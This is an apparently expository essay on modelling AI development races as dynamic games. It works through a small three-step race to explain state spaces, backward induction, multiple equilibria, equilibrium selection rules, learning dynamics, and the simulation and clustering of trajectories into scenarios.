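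The arrows in the original race always lead to states with fewer steps left. *Recursive Lexicographical Search* (Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning, 2015) calls games like this "directional" because some states can only come after others, whatever the players do. The modeller can therefore start solving from the end. In *The Power Game*, the gap can widen and narrow again, so the graph has loops. A three-period version in the same paper avoids loops by recording how many periods remain. With 41 possible gaps, this version has 123 combinations of gap and date, each with a table of 49 pairs of choices.

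### How fast the graph grows

If three developers each choose among five levels of investment, their choices can combine in 125 ways each period. Over ten periods, there are 5^30 possible histories, or about 9.3 × 10^20. A computer that examined a billion of them every second would need almost 30,000 years.

If each developer's position is one of 20 levels of capability, however, there are only 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 capability states. Each state has 125 combinations of choices, so if luck plays no part, the graph has at most a million arrows, which a laptop can handle. Recording the date as well would give 80,000 states.

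The graph can still become too large when the state records more about each developer. If each of the three also has ten possible levels of money, the 8,000 states become 8 million. If capability is instead recorded as which of 20 technologies a developer has, and these can be acquired in any order, each developer has about a million possible combinations, and the three together have more than 10^18.

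### Making the graph smaller

The simplest way to shrink the graph is to use coarser levels. Halving the number of capability levels in the example above cuts the 8,000 states to 1,000. But a developer that gains 0.4 of a level each period will never advance if the modeller always rounds to the nearest level. The modeller can instead move the developer up one level with probability 0.4 each period, which gives the right average rate but makes steady progress random.

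Allowing only coarse levels of investment can also mislead the modeller. *The Power Game* shows that laboratories with equal capability may appear content to do nothing only because the smallest investment allowed is too large. Suppose x units of training bring a benefit of x and cost x²/2. One unit brings a benefit of 1 and costs 0.5, so a laboratory would train. Three units bring 3 and cost 4.5, so if the only choices were zero and three, it would not train, and the model would show a truce that disappears once smaller investments are allowed.

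If the developers are identical, the modeller can treat mirror images, such as A ahead by one step and B ahead by one step, as one state. This reduces the three-step race from five unfinished states to four, and the 8,000 states above to 1,540. Riggins and McPherson do the same in noughts and crosses, where the nine first moves reduce to a corner, an edge or the centre. Modellers who merge mirror images in a race also assume that developers in mirrored positions behave alike. This excludes equilibria in which one developer is always bold and the other always gives way, although the game's rules allow them.

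Pruning removes branches that the modeller does not expect anyone to take. Some pruning is harmless. A developer with one step left finishes with either kind of research, so it never gains by paying 3 for the fast kind. Removing that option cuts the 19 histories to nine without changing any sensible decision. Removing a branch because its outcome looks bad for everyone is much riskier. At (2,2), both developers lose 0.5 if both choose fast. If the modeller deletes this outcome, the model no longer includes the loss that might have deterred them from choosing fast.

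Sometimes the pruning comes from the choice of equilibrium. *Entry, Exit, and Technological Progress in Markov-Perfect Duopoly* (2026) considers only equilibria in which a company with better technology never leaves the market while a less advanced rival stays. This restriction helps make its two-company model quick to solve and seems reasonable for ordinary industries. In an AI race, it would exclude the possibility that a leader withdraws for safety reasons while a laggard carries on.

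Another approach expands only the part of the tree that a search reaches. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) builds artificial games in this way and varies how unforgiving they are. At the harshest setting, every wrong move at a decisive point loses the game, so a search that misses one branch can misjudge all the positions that lead to it. Sampling can also miss rare events. If a disaster occurs in one race in a hundred, a sample of 100 races has more than a one-in-three chance of containing no disasters.

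In *Tree Search for Simultaneous Move Games via Equilibrium Approximation*, Yu, Olshevsky and Chin (2024) developed a sampled search for games in which players choose at the same time. Their program plays many games and records the states it reaches. It then works backwards from the last period, using neural networks to estimate how much each combination of choices is worth. They tested it on card, football and combat games, among others.

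Their method aims for a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is easier to approximate than a Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the players' choices may be linked, as if they all followed a shared signal, and no player can gain by committing to a fixed action in advance instead. In the chicken game of the first section, a coin toss could decide which developer expands and which holds. Each developer's expected payoff would be 4, compared with 3.5 if it always expanded or always held while the other obeyed the coin. The developers would never both expand, whereas they do so a quarter of the time in the mixed Nash equilibrium. A modeller who used this method for an AI race could therefore miss the dangerous paths, because the solution may assume coordination that secretive rivals don't have.

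### When histories must stay separate

In the three-step race, the developers can reach (1,1) by both choosing fast, which costs them 3 each, or by taking two slow steps, which costs nothing. The modeller can still merge the two outcomes into one state, because past spending doesn't affect what the developers can do or earn from (1,1) onward. The costs stay on the arrows, so the modeller still includes them when adding up the payoffs along a trajectory.

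Now suppose that each developer needs four steps and can afford fast research only once. If both take two slow steps, they reach (2,2) with their money intact, and either can finish in the next period. If both choose fast at the start, they also reach (2,2), but they are out of money and need two more periods. If the modeller merges these histories into one state, developers with no money will be able to pay for fast research. To prevent this, the state must record the money each developer has left.

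When developers make agreements, the state may need to record whether anyone has cheated. If A and B have promised each other to choose slow, they can reach (1,1) by keeping this promise for two periods or by both breaking it in the first. They can respond to broken promises only if they can tell these histories apart. The Markov restriction, which *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes as usual in studies of industries, leaves this record out unless cheating has a material consequence, such as a fine. It can therefore exclude equilibria that are better for both developers, as Fudenberg and Koh show for some races with a constant risk of disaster.

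Sometimes the modeller doesn't know in advance which parts of the past matter. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) sets out a method for games that exist only as a detailed computer simulation. The modeller draws a simplified tree of the main decisions and chance events, then uses the simulation to estimate the payoffs at the end of each path. Each path has its own estimate, so the modeller can account for the past without listing everything about it that matters. But every path needs enough simulated races to estimate its payoffs, and those estimates average over any events left out of the tree.

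## How are equilibria found from each state, and why are there often several?

What a developer should spend this year depends on what it expects to happen next year. Backward induction gets around this by starting where there is no next year. In Harris and Vickers's race, the developers took turns, so the modeller could work back one decision at a time. When developers set budgets simultaneously, each state needs a payoff table, and the modeller solves the tables in order:

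1. Take a state whose possible next states all have continuation values already.
2. For every combination of choices, add this period's payoffs to the discounted continuation values of the next state.
3. Find a Nash equilibrium of the table.
4. Record each developer's continuation value and use it in the tables of earlier states.

Economists write one developer's problem as a Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. For Developer A it is

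V_A(s) = max over a of E[ u_A(s, a, b) + δ V_A(s′) ]

V_A(s) is A's continuation value in state s, u_A is what A earns this period if it chooses a and B chooses b, and s′ is the next state. E is the average over luck, and over B's choice if B randomises. B has its own equation, which contains A's choice. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, every developer's equation holds in every state at once.

### The three-step race, solved

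In the three-step race, slow research moves a developer one step at no cost, and fast research moves it two steps at a cost of 3. A developer that finishes alone gets 10, a tie gives each developer 2.5, and δ is 0.9.

At (1,1), neither developer pays for speed and each gets 2.5. At (1,2), A finishes with slow research, and B also stays slow because speeding up would only let it tie, at a loss. A gets 10 and B gets 0. At (2,1), the payoffs are reversed.

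If both developers go slow at (2,2), they reach (1,1) one period later, which is worth 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 to each. A developer that goes fast alone finishes at once and earns 10 − 3 = 7.

| State (2,2) | B slow | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A slow | 2.25, 2.25 | 0, 7 |
| A fast | 7, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

This is a game of chicken with three equilibria: A alone goes fast, B alone goes fast, or both randomise. If B goes fast with probability q, A's expected payoff is 2.25(1 − q) from slow research and 7(1 − q) − 0.5q from fast research. These payoffs are equal when q is 19/21, or about 90 per cent. Each developer's expected payoff is then 2.25 × 2/21 = 3/14, or about 0.21.

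So (2,2) has three possible pairs of continuation values, and the modeller has to carry each pair back to (3,3) separately. The rest of the table at (3,3) is the same for all three. A developer that goes fast alone gets 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 and its rival gets 0. If both go fast, each gets 0.9 × 2.5 − 3 = −0.75.

If both developers expect A to go fast and win at (2,2), then both going slow at (3,3) is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 to A and nothing to B.

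| State (3,3), if A would win at (2,2) | B slow | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A slow | 6.3, 0 | 0, 6 |
| A fast | 6, 0 | −0.75, −0.75 |

A now does better with slow research whatever B does. B knows this and knows that A will win if B waits, so B goes fast immediately, reaches (2,1) and wins.

Against a slow rival, A finishes in the second period whether it pays for speed now or next period. Waiting saves 0.3, because a cost of 3 discounted by one period is 2.7. That small saving is enough to make A wait, and B takes advantage of the delay. But if both developers expect B to win at (2,2), A goes fast at (3,3) and wins.

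If the developers expect to randomise at (2,2), both going slow at (3,3) is worth only 0.9 × 3/14 = 27/140, or about 0.19, to each. The table is then another game of chicken, with three equilibria. In the mixed equilibrium, each developer goes fast with probability 271/306, or about 89 per cent.

| What they would do at (2,2) | What they do at (3,3) | A's value | B's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fast, B slow | A slow, B fast | 0 | 6 |
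| A slow, B fast | A fast, B slow | 6 | 0 |
| Each fast with probability 19/21 | A fast, B slow | 6 | 0 |
| Each fast with probability 19/21 | A slow, B fast | 0 | 6 |
| Each fast with probability 19/21 | Each fast with probability 271/306 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The race therefore has five Markov perfect equilibria. In two of them, B goes fast at the start. An observer couldn't tell these two apart, because they differ only at (2,2), which play never reaches. When both developers randomise throughout, they waste almost the whole prize. If both always chose slow, they would earn 2.025 each, about 90 times as much as when they randomise, but neither would keep to that plan.

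The reversal is also sensitive to small changes in the payoffs. Suppose a developer that is ahead after the first period immediately earns an extra 0.5, perhaps from selling its better model. Going fast alone at (3,3) is then worth 6.5, more than the 6.3 from waiting. Every continuation now leads to a game of chicken at (3,3), and the number of equilibria rises from five to nine. A modeller who left out this small source of income would be wrong about both who can win and how many equilibria there are.

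### Races with no last state

If the graph has loops, as in *The Power Game*, there is no last state and the modeller has to start from a guess. In value iteration, a program guesses a value for every state, uses these values to fill in the tables, solves the tables, and uses the results as the next guess.

This always works for a single decision-maker, because each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by δ or less. With δ at 0.925, as in several well-known industry models, 60 passes reduce the error to under 1 per cent of its original size. Doraszelski and Judd (2012) point out in *Avoiding the curse of dimensionality in dynamic stochastic games* that this δ implies periods of almost four years if companies can borrow at a real interest rate of 2 per cent. AI developers revise their plans much more often, so a model of them needs far shorter periods. With monthly periods and the same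 interest rate, the same reduction in error would take about 2,800 passes.

With several developers, even this slow progress isn't certain. *Computing Markov-Perfect Nash Equilibria* (Pakes and McGuire, 1994) sets out the method economists usually start from. The program stores a strategy and a value for every company in every state. On each pass, it replaces each company's investment with the best response to the others' stored strategies, and it stops when the strategies and values hardly change. They may never stop changing, because each update alters the problem the other companies face.

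The table at (2,2) shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a program starts by guessing that both developers go slow. The best response to a slow rival is fast, so the program switches both to fast. The best response to a fast rival is slow, so it switches both back, and so on forever. Iskhakov and colleagues recount that Dubé, Hitsch and Chintagunta reported similar oscillations in 2010 when they solved a model of competing platforms, especially where it had several equilibria.

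The oscillation is easy to stop, but each way of stopping it leads to a particular equilibrium. If the program updates A first and then lets B respond to A's new choice, it stops with A fast and B slow. If it updates B first, the roles are reversed. If it changes both probabilities a little at a time from the same starting point, they end up hovering around 19/21. A programmer could choose among these methods without knowing that the choice would decide who wins the whole race. Doraszelski and Pakes made the general point in 2007 that an algorithm that computes one equilibrium has also selected one, and Iskhakov and colleagues take it up.

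### How long it takes

Running time is a separate problem. To evaluate one choice, a program has to average over every state that might come next. If each of N companies can move to K different positions, there are K^N possible next states. With 14 companies and three positions each, there are nearly 4.8 million.

Doraszelski and Judd avoid most of this work by treating time as continuous. Companies still choose simultaneously, but successes arrive at random moments, and two never arrive at the same instant. The program then needs only (K − 1)N terms, which is 28 in this example. One pass took 2.93 seconds instead of more than 84 hours. The continuous-time version needs more passes, but it reached an equilibrium in about 20 minutes, while the discrete-time version would have taken over a year.

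The gain is much smaller in a race between a few developers, because three developers with three possible moves each lead to only 27 next states. The gain is large again if the state records more about each developer. If five developers can each gain, lose or keep capability and, independently, money, K is 9 and there are 59,049 next states, compared with 40 terms in continuous time. But continuous time also requires progress to arrive at random moments, which rules out the fixed steps of the three-step race.

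Pakes and McGuire (2001), in *Stochastic Algorithms, Symmetric Markov Perfect Equilibrium, and the 'Curse' of Dimensionality*, keep ordinary periods but avoid calculating exact expected values. Their program simulates the industry and uses the average of the returns it has seen so far instead. This works best in states that the simulation visits often, so a rare state, such as the aftermath of an accident, would have a poor estimate until the simulation had reached it many times.

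*Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games* (Blevins, 2025) studies models in which players make decisions one at a time. The computation needed to form expectations then grows in proportion to the number of players. There also tend to be fewer equilibria, though Blevins notes that there can still be more than one.

The three-step race has a single equilibrium if the players take turns. If A chooses first in each period and B sees that choice before responding, A goes fast at (3,3), B gives way, and A wins. B wins if the order is reversed. The equilibrium is unique only because the modeller has decided who moves first, and for two secretive companies planning next year's computing budgets, there may be no fact about who does.

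### Finding all of them

A homotopy method starts with an easy version of the game and gradually changes it into the hard one, following the equilibrium as it moves. The easy version often has large random shocks to the companies' costs, which make each company's behaviour less sensitive to its rival's. Iskhakov and colleagues plot every equilibrium of one of their models as these shocks shrink. With large shocks there is only one equilibrium. As the shocks get smaller, its path splits repeatedly, and new equilibria appear on separate paths that don't connect to it, so a program that follows the original path will never find them.

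Their own method, recursive lexicographical search, looks for every equilibrium. It works like a mileage counter with a wheel for each state and a position on the wheel for each equilibrium in that state. The program solves the game backward with every wheel in its first position, then tries the other positions on the wheel for the earliest state. Next, it turns the wheel for a later state and solves the earlier states again.

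The number of equilibria at one state can depend on which equilibrium is chosen at another. In the three-step race, (3,3) has one equilibrium if either developer would go fast alone at (2,2), but three if both would randomise there. Either developer could be the one to go fast alone, so the race has 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 combinations of equilibria. If each of the five states had three equilibria regardless of the others, there would be 243 combinations.

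Iskhakov and colleagues used an ordinary laptop to test the search on a model of two companies that compete on price and decide whether to buy the latest production technology. In the version where the companies move simultaneously, each state has one, three or five equilibria.

| Possible cost levels | States | Equilibria of the whole game | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 127 | 0.008 seconds |
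| 4 | 30 | 46,707 | 0.334 seconds |
| 5 | 55 | 192,736,405 | 45 minutes |

The program solves each equilibrium very quickly, but the number of equilibria is a problem. Between the top row and the bottom one, the number of states roughly quadruples, while the number of equilibria grows by a factor of about 1.5 million. These equilibria also describe very different industries. In some, one company earns everything a monopolist could, and in another neither makes a profit. Companies often overtake each other, although earlier economists had conjectured that one company would make all the investments.

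When the companies take turns to invest and technology improves every period, the five-level model has a single equilibrium, and the search finds it in 0.006 seconds. If the turns come at random instead, there can again be millions of equilibria.

The search works only for directional games, so a modeller has to group the states in any loop into one stage and find all the equilibria of that stage together. If a lead can grow and shrink throughout the race, solving that stage may be as hard as the original problem.

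### What PPAD-completeness means

Computer scientists have shown that finding a Nash equilibrium of a payoff table is "PPAD-complete", even for two players. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but an algorithm may have to follow an extremely long path to reach it. A fast method for any PPAD-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

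Equilibria are easy to find in small tables, but finding them can become impractical as tables grow. Once a modeller knows which actions each developer uses with positive probability, the probabilities usually follow from simple equations, so a crude search can try every combination of sets of actions. With two actions per developer, there are nine combinations. With seven, the number of investment levels in *The Power Game*, there are 16,129, which a computer can check quickly. With 50, there are about 10^30, which is too many to try.

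PPAD-completeness describes the difficulty of finding one equilibrium, and John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one. It doesn't apply to two-player games in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, which computers can solve efficiently, but AI races are rarely like this because both developers can lose. Checking whether a table has a second equilibrium is NP-hard, which most computer scientists consider a worse kind of difficulty. So with a few developers and a few investment levels, the number of states and the number of equilibria will usually become a problem long before the difficulty of solving any single table does.

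In *Swim till You Sink*, Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024) cite the difficulty of computing equilibria, and of choosing between them, as reasons to describe games by how players adapt rather than by their equilibria. The computational argument has some force for very large games, because real players can hardly be expected to reach an equilibrium that no computer can find. It has little force at (2,2), where three equilibria are known and the hard part is predicting which one the developers will play.

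### Rules for choosing

The most common rule is symmetry, which requires identical developers to use the same strategy. *Entry, Exit, and Technological Progress in Markov-Perfect Duopoly* gives the usual defence, which is that Markov strategies should depend only on what affects payoffs, and a company's name doesn't. In the three-step race, only the equilibrium in which both developers randomise at (2,2) and (3,3) is symmetric.

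But identical companies can behave differently. In the technology model that Iskhakov and colleagues solved, the vast majority of equilibria are asymmetric. Real developers also have histories, leaders and public commitments that everyone could use to predict which of them will give way, even if none of these changes the payoffs.

Mixed equilibria also respond strangely to policy. Suppose a tax raises A's cost of fast research from 3 to 4, while B's stays at 3. In the mixed equilibrium at (2,2), A still goes fast with probability 19/21, because that probability keeps B indifferent between its two options. B's probability falls from 19/21 to 5/7, which is what keeps A indifferent at its higher cost. A forecaster who relied on this equilibrium would therefore have to believe that the tax on A slows B and not A.

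Another rule, risk dominance, favours the equilibrium that is safer when a developer is unsure what its rival will do. In the stag hunt from the first section, each developer lost 2 if anyone expanded. Suppose a developer thinks its rival is equally likely to hold or expand. With that loss, holding and expanding are both worth 2.5, so the rule selects neither equilibrium. With a loss of 1.5, holding is worth 2.75 and expanding 3, so the rule selects the equilibrium where both expand, even though both would earn more by holding. With a loss of 3, it selects the one where both hold.

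In a game of chicken between identical developers, risk dominance does not determine which one gives way. If the developers differ, it can, but the result may be odd. Suppose A's fast research costs 2.8 instead of 3. The rule multiplies the two developers' losses from deviating alone from each equilibrium and selects the equilibrium with the larger product. At (2,2), the product is 4.95 × 0.5 = 2.475 for the equilibrium in which A goes fast and 0.3 × 4.75 = 1.425 for the one in which B does, so A wins from that state. Given that result, at (3,3) A waits while B goes fast and wins the race. A modeller who applied the rule state by state would conclude that A lost because it was more efficient.

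In a quantal response equilibrium, developers choose better options more often but don't always choose the best one. A number λ measures how strongly they respond to differences in payoff. In the usual version, the odds of choosing fast over slow are e^(λd), where d is the expected payoff from fast minus the expected payoff from slow. At (2,2), each developer goes fast half the time if λ is 0. If λ is 0.5, the only equilibrium has each going fast about 66 per cent of the time.

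This allows for mistakes, which real developers surely make. But the equilibrium is unique only while λ is below about 0.94. Above that, there are also equilibria in which one developer is usually fast and the other usually slow. A modeller who follows the original equilibrium as λ rises further will reach the mixed equilibrium and miss the other two, as can also happen with a homotopy method. The forecast therefore depends on λ, which can't be worked out from the payoffs. Experimenters can estimate it from hundreds of repeated choices, but no such record exists for decisions about whether to race for AGI.

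### Letting the developers learn

Hakim and colleagues study where players end up if they keep adjusting their actions. In their model, players gradually shift towards actions that do better against what the others are currently doing, with a little random noise. This is a noisy form of the replicator dynamic from evolutionary biology, which *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (2025) describes as the continuous-time counterpart of multiplicative weights, a standard learning algorithm.

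To see where learning leads, the modeller draws an arrow from one combination of actions to another whenever one player can make that change alone without lowering their own payoff. A sink equilibrium is a group of combinations connected by arrows, with no arrows leading out of the group. At (2,2), arrows lead from "both slow" and "both fast" to the two combinations in which one developer goes fast and the other gives way. No arrows lead out of those two, so each is a sink. The mixed equilibrium is not a sink, so learning rules it out, even though it is the only symmetric equilibrium.

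It also gives probabilities instead of a single choice. Hakim and colleagues calculate them with a simplified process in which larger gains make a move more likely. If A and B are identical and both start slow, each has an even chance of ending up as the fast one. If A's fast research costs 2.8, A's chance is 51 per cent when both start slow and 62.5 per cent when both start fast. Risk dominance selects A in both cases. A 51 per cent chance seems to reflect such a small advantage more sensibly, but it depends on where the learning starts, which the modeller has to assume.

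Sometimes learning never settles, as in the second section's race with a leader one step from the finish and a follower two steps away, where one of them always has a reason to change its plan. The leader can advance or sprint, the follower can quit or sprint, and these four combinations form a loop, which is the sink. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) proves that when a sink equilibrium is a cycle, the replicator dynamic is drawn to it, however large or small the gains along it are. Hakim and colleagues also cite a 2023 proof that, for some games, no learning process always leads to a Nash equilibrium.

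The calculations are manageable for a single table. Hakim and colleagues used a laptop to estimate the results for random games of two to 12 players to within about 1 per cent. A whole race is much harder, because a strategy has to cover every state. They note that finding sink equilibria from a game tree is PSPACE-complete, which is thought to be much harder than PPAD, and they leave such games as an open problem.

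A more basic objection is that people learn by playing the same game repeatedly, but a race reaches (2,2) at most once. Developers might learn from earlier product launches or from war games, which could make the idea reasonable for routine budget decisions, but it is much less convincing for the last step before AGI.

### A case with one answer

*Entry, Exit, and Technological Progress in Markov-Perfect Duopoly* shows how much a modeller has to assume to get a single answer. In its model, each company's technology improves by chance, and the companies decide only whether to enter, stay or leave. Sometimes either company could make a profit alone, but both would lose money if both stayed. This is the game of chicken again, and it has three possible equilibria: the less advanced company leaves, the more advanced one leaves, or both randomise.

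The paper requires symmetry and rules out equilibria in which the more advanced company exits while a weaker rival stays. It calls this second restriction "natural" because more profitable companies survive more often in real industries, and because a planner maximizing social benefit would not keep the worse company and lose the better one. The remaining equilibria all give the same probabilities for how the industry develops, so the paper calls the equilibrium "essentially unique".

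The restriction also helps with loops. When two equally advanced companies both randomise between staying and leaving, staying must be worth the same as leaving, which is zero. The program can therefore set their continuation values to zero without working out what happens next, and treat such states as ends of the game. Computing one equilibrium took 10.2 seconds on a single processor core.

The result doesn't carry over directly to AI races. The paper limits it to two companies that choose whether to continue, not how much to invest, and the amount of investment is the main choice in a race. In the three-step race, symmetry alone would narrow down the equilibria. The "natural" requirement would have no effect, because the leader already wins at (1,2) and the developers are level in both states where the equilibrium is in doubt.

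Data can sometimes identify the equilibrium. Iskhakov's *Structural Estimation of Directional Dynamic Games with Multiple Equilibria* describes a method that estimates a model's payoffs and identifies which equilibria companies are playing. Where the data are not enough to identify the equilibrium, a modeller can report the range across all equilibria, as Reguant and Pareschi did in 2023 for the effects of policies. In the three-step race, A's value at the start can be anything from 0 to 6 depending on the equilibrium, so the model is useless for predicting the winner. It is much better at predicting whether developers will rush, because in all five equilibria there is at least a 98 per cent chance that one or both go fast in the first period.

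## How do equilibria become trajectories, and trajectories become scenarios?

An equilibrium specifies each developer's action, or the probability of each possible action, in every state of the race. To produce a trajectory, the modeller starts at the present state and plays these strategies forward, repeating this many times if chance plays a part. The modeller then groups the resulting trajectories into a few scenarios that people can discuss.

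No published study of AI developers appears to run the whole sequence from research investments through equilibria to grouped paths. *The Power Game* comes closest. It solves a three-period race between two laboratories, but only to check that such a game can be solved once the modeller has picked a grid and a rule for choosing equilibria. Root works through a series of separate games between the United States and China, adding new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes. Less visible work may exist, for example at Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds software for studying the strategic dynamics of AI competition.

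Forecasters have wanted something like this for years. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked a panel of experts to rate research questions from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. Finding the most plausible paths to AI that would transform society scored 4.2 for importance but only 2.83 for feasibility, against an average of 3.35. The experts also rated methods, including simulation and scenario analysis, but none was described as game theory.

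### Playing the strategies forward

Forward simulation works as it does in Ericson and Pakes's model of an industry. The computer looks up what each developer does in the current state, draws any chance events, and repeats from the next state until the race ends. If a developer randomises, the computer draws its action using the probabilities in its strategy, independently of its rival's draw. The computer records the choices and spending in each run, then starts a new one.

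In the three-step race, fast research costs 3 and slow research is free. In one of the race's five equilibria, each developer randomises at both (3,3) and (2,2), going fast with probability 0.886 at (3,3). The computer draws a number between 0 and 1 for each developer. If it draws 0.42 for A and 0.93 for B, A goes fast and B goes slow, so the race moves to (1,2). Both then go slow, and A wins in period 2. If fast research sometimes failed, the computer would draw another number to determine whether A's research had worked.

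The sampled search by Yu and colleagues runs a similar loop before solving the game, with actions drawn from provisional strategies.

The three-step race is small enough that it doesn't need simulation. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the following figures for the equilibrium in which both developers randomise throughout.

| What the developers do | Result | Total spending | Probability |
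|---|---|---|---|
| Both go fast at once | Joint finish, period 2 | 6 | 78.4% |
| A alone goes fast at once | A wins, period 2 | 3 | 10.1% |
| B alone goes fast at once | B wins, period 2 | 3 | 10.1% |
| Both wait, then both go fast | Joint finish, period 2 | 6 | 1.1% |
| Both wait, then A alone goes fast | A wins, period 2 | 3 | 0.1% |
| Both wait, then B alone goes fast | B wins, period 2 | 3 | 0.1% |
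| Both go slow throughout | Joint finish, period 3 | 0 | 0.01% |

The rules allow 19 histories, but only these seven can happen in equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium, about 80 per cent of races end in a joint finish, and total spending averages 5.4. In the other four equilibria, one developer goes fast alone at the start and wins, so no races end in a joint finish, and total spending is 3.

The arrival date is period 2 in all five equilibria, except in about one race in 8,400 in the mixed equilibrium. This forecast looks sturdy more because of the rules than because of the developers' reasoning. No developer can finish in period 1, and all have finished by period 3. If both developers chose by coin toss, 15 races out of 16 would still end in period 2.

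In a larger race, the modeller has to simulate. With 1,000 runs of the mixed equilibrium, the estimated share of joint finishes would typically be off by a little over one percentage point, which hardly matters. But rare paths may not appear at all, as with a sampled tree. A modeller who cares about restraint or accidents should therefore calculate the probability of such a path directly, or sample rare branches more often and then give those runs less weight.

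Fudenberg and Koh show that in continuous time, strategies may not determine which path the race takes. Suppose two companies start with no capability, while the safety threshold starts at 1 and rises by 0.5 a year. Each company advances by 1 a year, except when its capability exactly equals the threshold, when it slows to the threshold's pace. They reach the threshold after two years. After four years, their capability is 3 if they stay on the threshold and 4 if they pass straight through it. Both paths follow the rule, because slowing for a single instant doesn't change how far they get. Fudenberg and Koh therefore specify separately which paths count, and value each strategy by the best path it allows. Dividing time into periods avoids the problem, because each company keeps its chosen speed for a whole period.

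### Why the paths differ

The percentages in the table come from the model, because the equilibrium specifies how often each developer goes fast. A random transition rule would also supply probabilities. But paths also differ because a race can have several equilibria and because the modeller doesn't know the true payoffs. The model doesn't give the probability of each equilibrium or of each possible set of payoffs.

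Changing just the value of a tie can change how the race ends. If each developer gets 1 from a tie instead of 2.5, the race still has five equilibria, but the share of joint finishes in the mixed one falls from 80 per cent to 58 per cent. If a tie is worth more than 3, it is worthwhile for a developer that has fallen behind at (1,2) to go fast and draw level, so going fast early no longer wins the race. In the only equilibrium left, both developers wait a period and then go fast at (2,2), so every race ends in a joint finish, though the date still doesn't change.

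Uncertainty about payoffs and uncertainty about equilibria can't always be handled separately. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives an example with only two strategies, always Safe and always Unsafe. The equilibria depend on the risk that a player who always chooses Unsafe loses everything. If that risk is below 51.5 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both players to be Unsafe. If it is above 92.1 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both to be Safe. Between those figures, both outcomes are equilibria.

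If a forecaster considers every level of risk from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely, the probability that both players are always Safe is between 7.9 and 48.5 per cent. Better information about the risk could narrow this range, but a forecaster who learned that the risk was exactly 70 per cent would still have both equilibria and no way to choose between them.

One way to handle multiple equilibria is to report only what holds in all of them. Fudenberg and Koh, for example, derive a limit on the probability of disaster by any given date that holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium of their race model. A limit is less informative than a probability, but deriving it doesn't require choosing an equilibrium.

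### Sorting paths into groups

A person can read seven paths, but a race with three developers, several budgets and ten periods produces far too many to read. Clustering lets a computer group them by similarity.

The modeller first chooses features, which are numbers that summarise a path. Obvious features for an AI race are the arrival date, the gap between the developers when the first one finishes, total spending, and how far capability exceeds safety. Two paths that differ only in something the modeller left out count as identical.

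The modeller next chooses how to measure the distance between paths. A simple measure divides the difference in each feature by that feature's full range, so that units don't matter, and adds up the results. Without the division, recording spending in dollars would leave the arrival date with almost no effect on the distance. In the three-step race, total spending runs from 0 to 6 and arrival from period 2 to period 3. The distance between "both go fast at once" and "A alone goes fast at once" is therefore 3/6 + 0 = 0.5, and the distance between "A alone goes fast at once" and "both go slow throughout" is 3/6 + 1 = 1.5.

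Hierarchical clustering starts with every path in its own group and repeatedly joins the two closest groups. With these two features, it first joins the paths that have the same spending and the same date. This leaves one group where both developers pay for speed, one where only one does, and one where neither does. At a distance of 0.5, it joins the first two into a group where at least one developer pays for speed. It adds the third only at a distance of 1.5 or more, depending on how the modeller measures the distance between groups. The modeller can stop at any point and see from the record of joins how much difference each join ignores.

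Another common method, k-medoids, needs the number of groups in advance. The computer picks that many paths as representatives and assigns every other path to the nearest one. It then makes the most central path in each group the new representative, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Each representative is a race that the model produced, so the modeller can describe it from start to finish. The better-known k-means method uses averages instead, and the average of a race that A wins and a race that B wins may not be a possible race.

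To choose the number of groups, modellers often compare silhouette scores. For one path, the score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance from the other paths in its group and b is its average distance from the paths in the nearest other group. A path that is 0.2 from its own group and 0.8 from the next one scores 0.75. A score near zero means that the path could as well belong to either group. The modeller tries several numbers of groups and compares the average scores. But a high average doesn't make a set of scenarios useful. With spending and arrival date as the features, a division into "somebody pays for speed" and "nobody does" looks very clean, yet the second group contains a single path that almost never happens.

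The last step is to test whether the groups are stable. The modeller draws a new sample of runs, clusters them again and checks how often the same pairs of paths end up together. Other useful checks are to change the weights on the features, drop one feature at a time, and switch between hierarchical clustering and k-medoids. A scenario that appears under only one set of weights mostly reflects those weights. But resampling runs from one equilibrium can't reveal paths that the equilibrium excludes. If A goes fast at the start in that equilibrium, every new sample will contain the same victory for A, so the groups will look stable.

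Even stable groups depend on which features the modeller chooses. Grouping the same seven paths by spending and dates produces quite different scenarios from grouping them by who wins.

| Features | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending and arrival date | Both pay for speed | One pays for speed | Neither pays, and the race takes longer |
| Winner | Joint finish | A wins | B wins |

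Grouping races by spending and dates puts a race that A wins with one that B wins. Grouping them only by winner puts the most expensive race with the cheapest, because both end in a joint finish. A safety regulator worried about hurried research would probably want the first grouping, and a government worried about a rival state would want the second. Neither is wrong, but a modeller who presents only one decides what readers will pay attention to.

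### Why a scenario's share of the runs is not its probability

Suppose a modeller runs the three-step race 1,000 times in each of its five equilibria. About 795 of the 5,000 runs, or 16 per cent, end in a joint finish. But an observer could distinguish only three patterns, because two equilibria always begin with A going fast alone and two with B going fast alone. If the modeller runs each pattern 1,000 times instead, the share of joint finishes is 27 per cent. A modeller who requires identical developers to behave alike would simulate only the mixed equilibrium and report 80 per cent.

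The race and its payoffs are the same in all three cases. The share changes because the modeller divides the runs differently, and an equal division is also a choice. The modeller also chooses how often each parameter value appears, so using a high value for a tie in half of the runs doesn't mean that a high value has a 50 per cent chance of being right.

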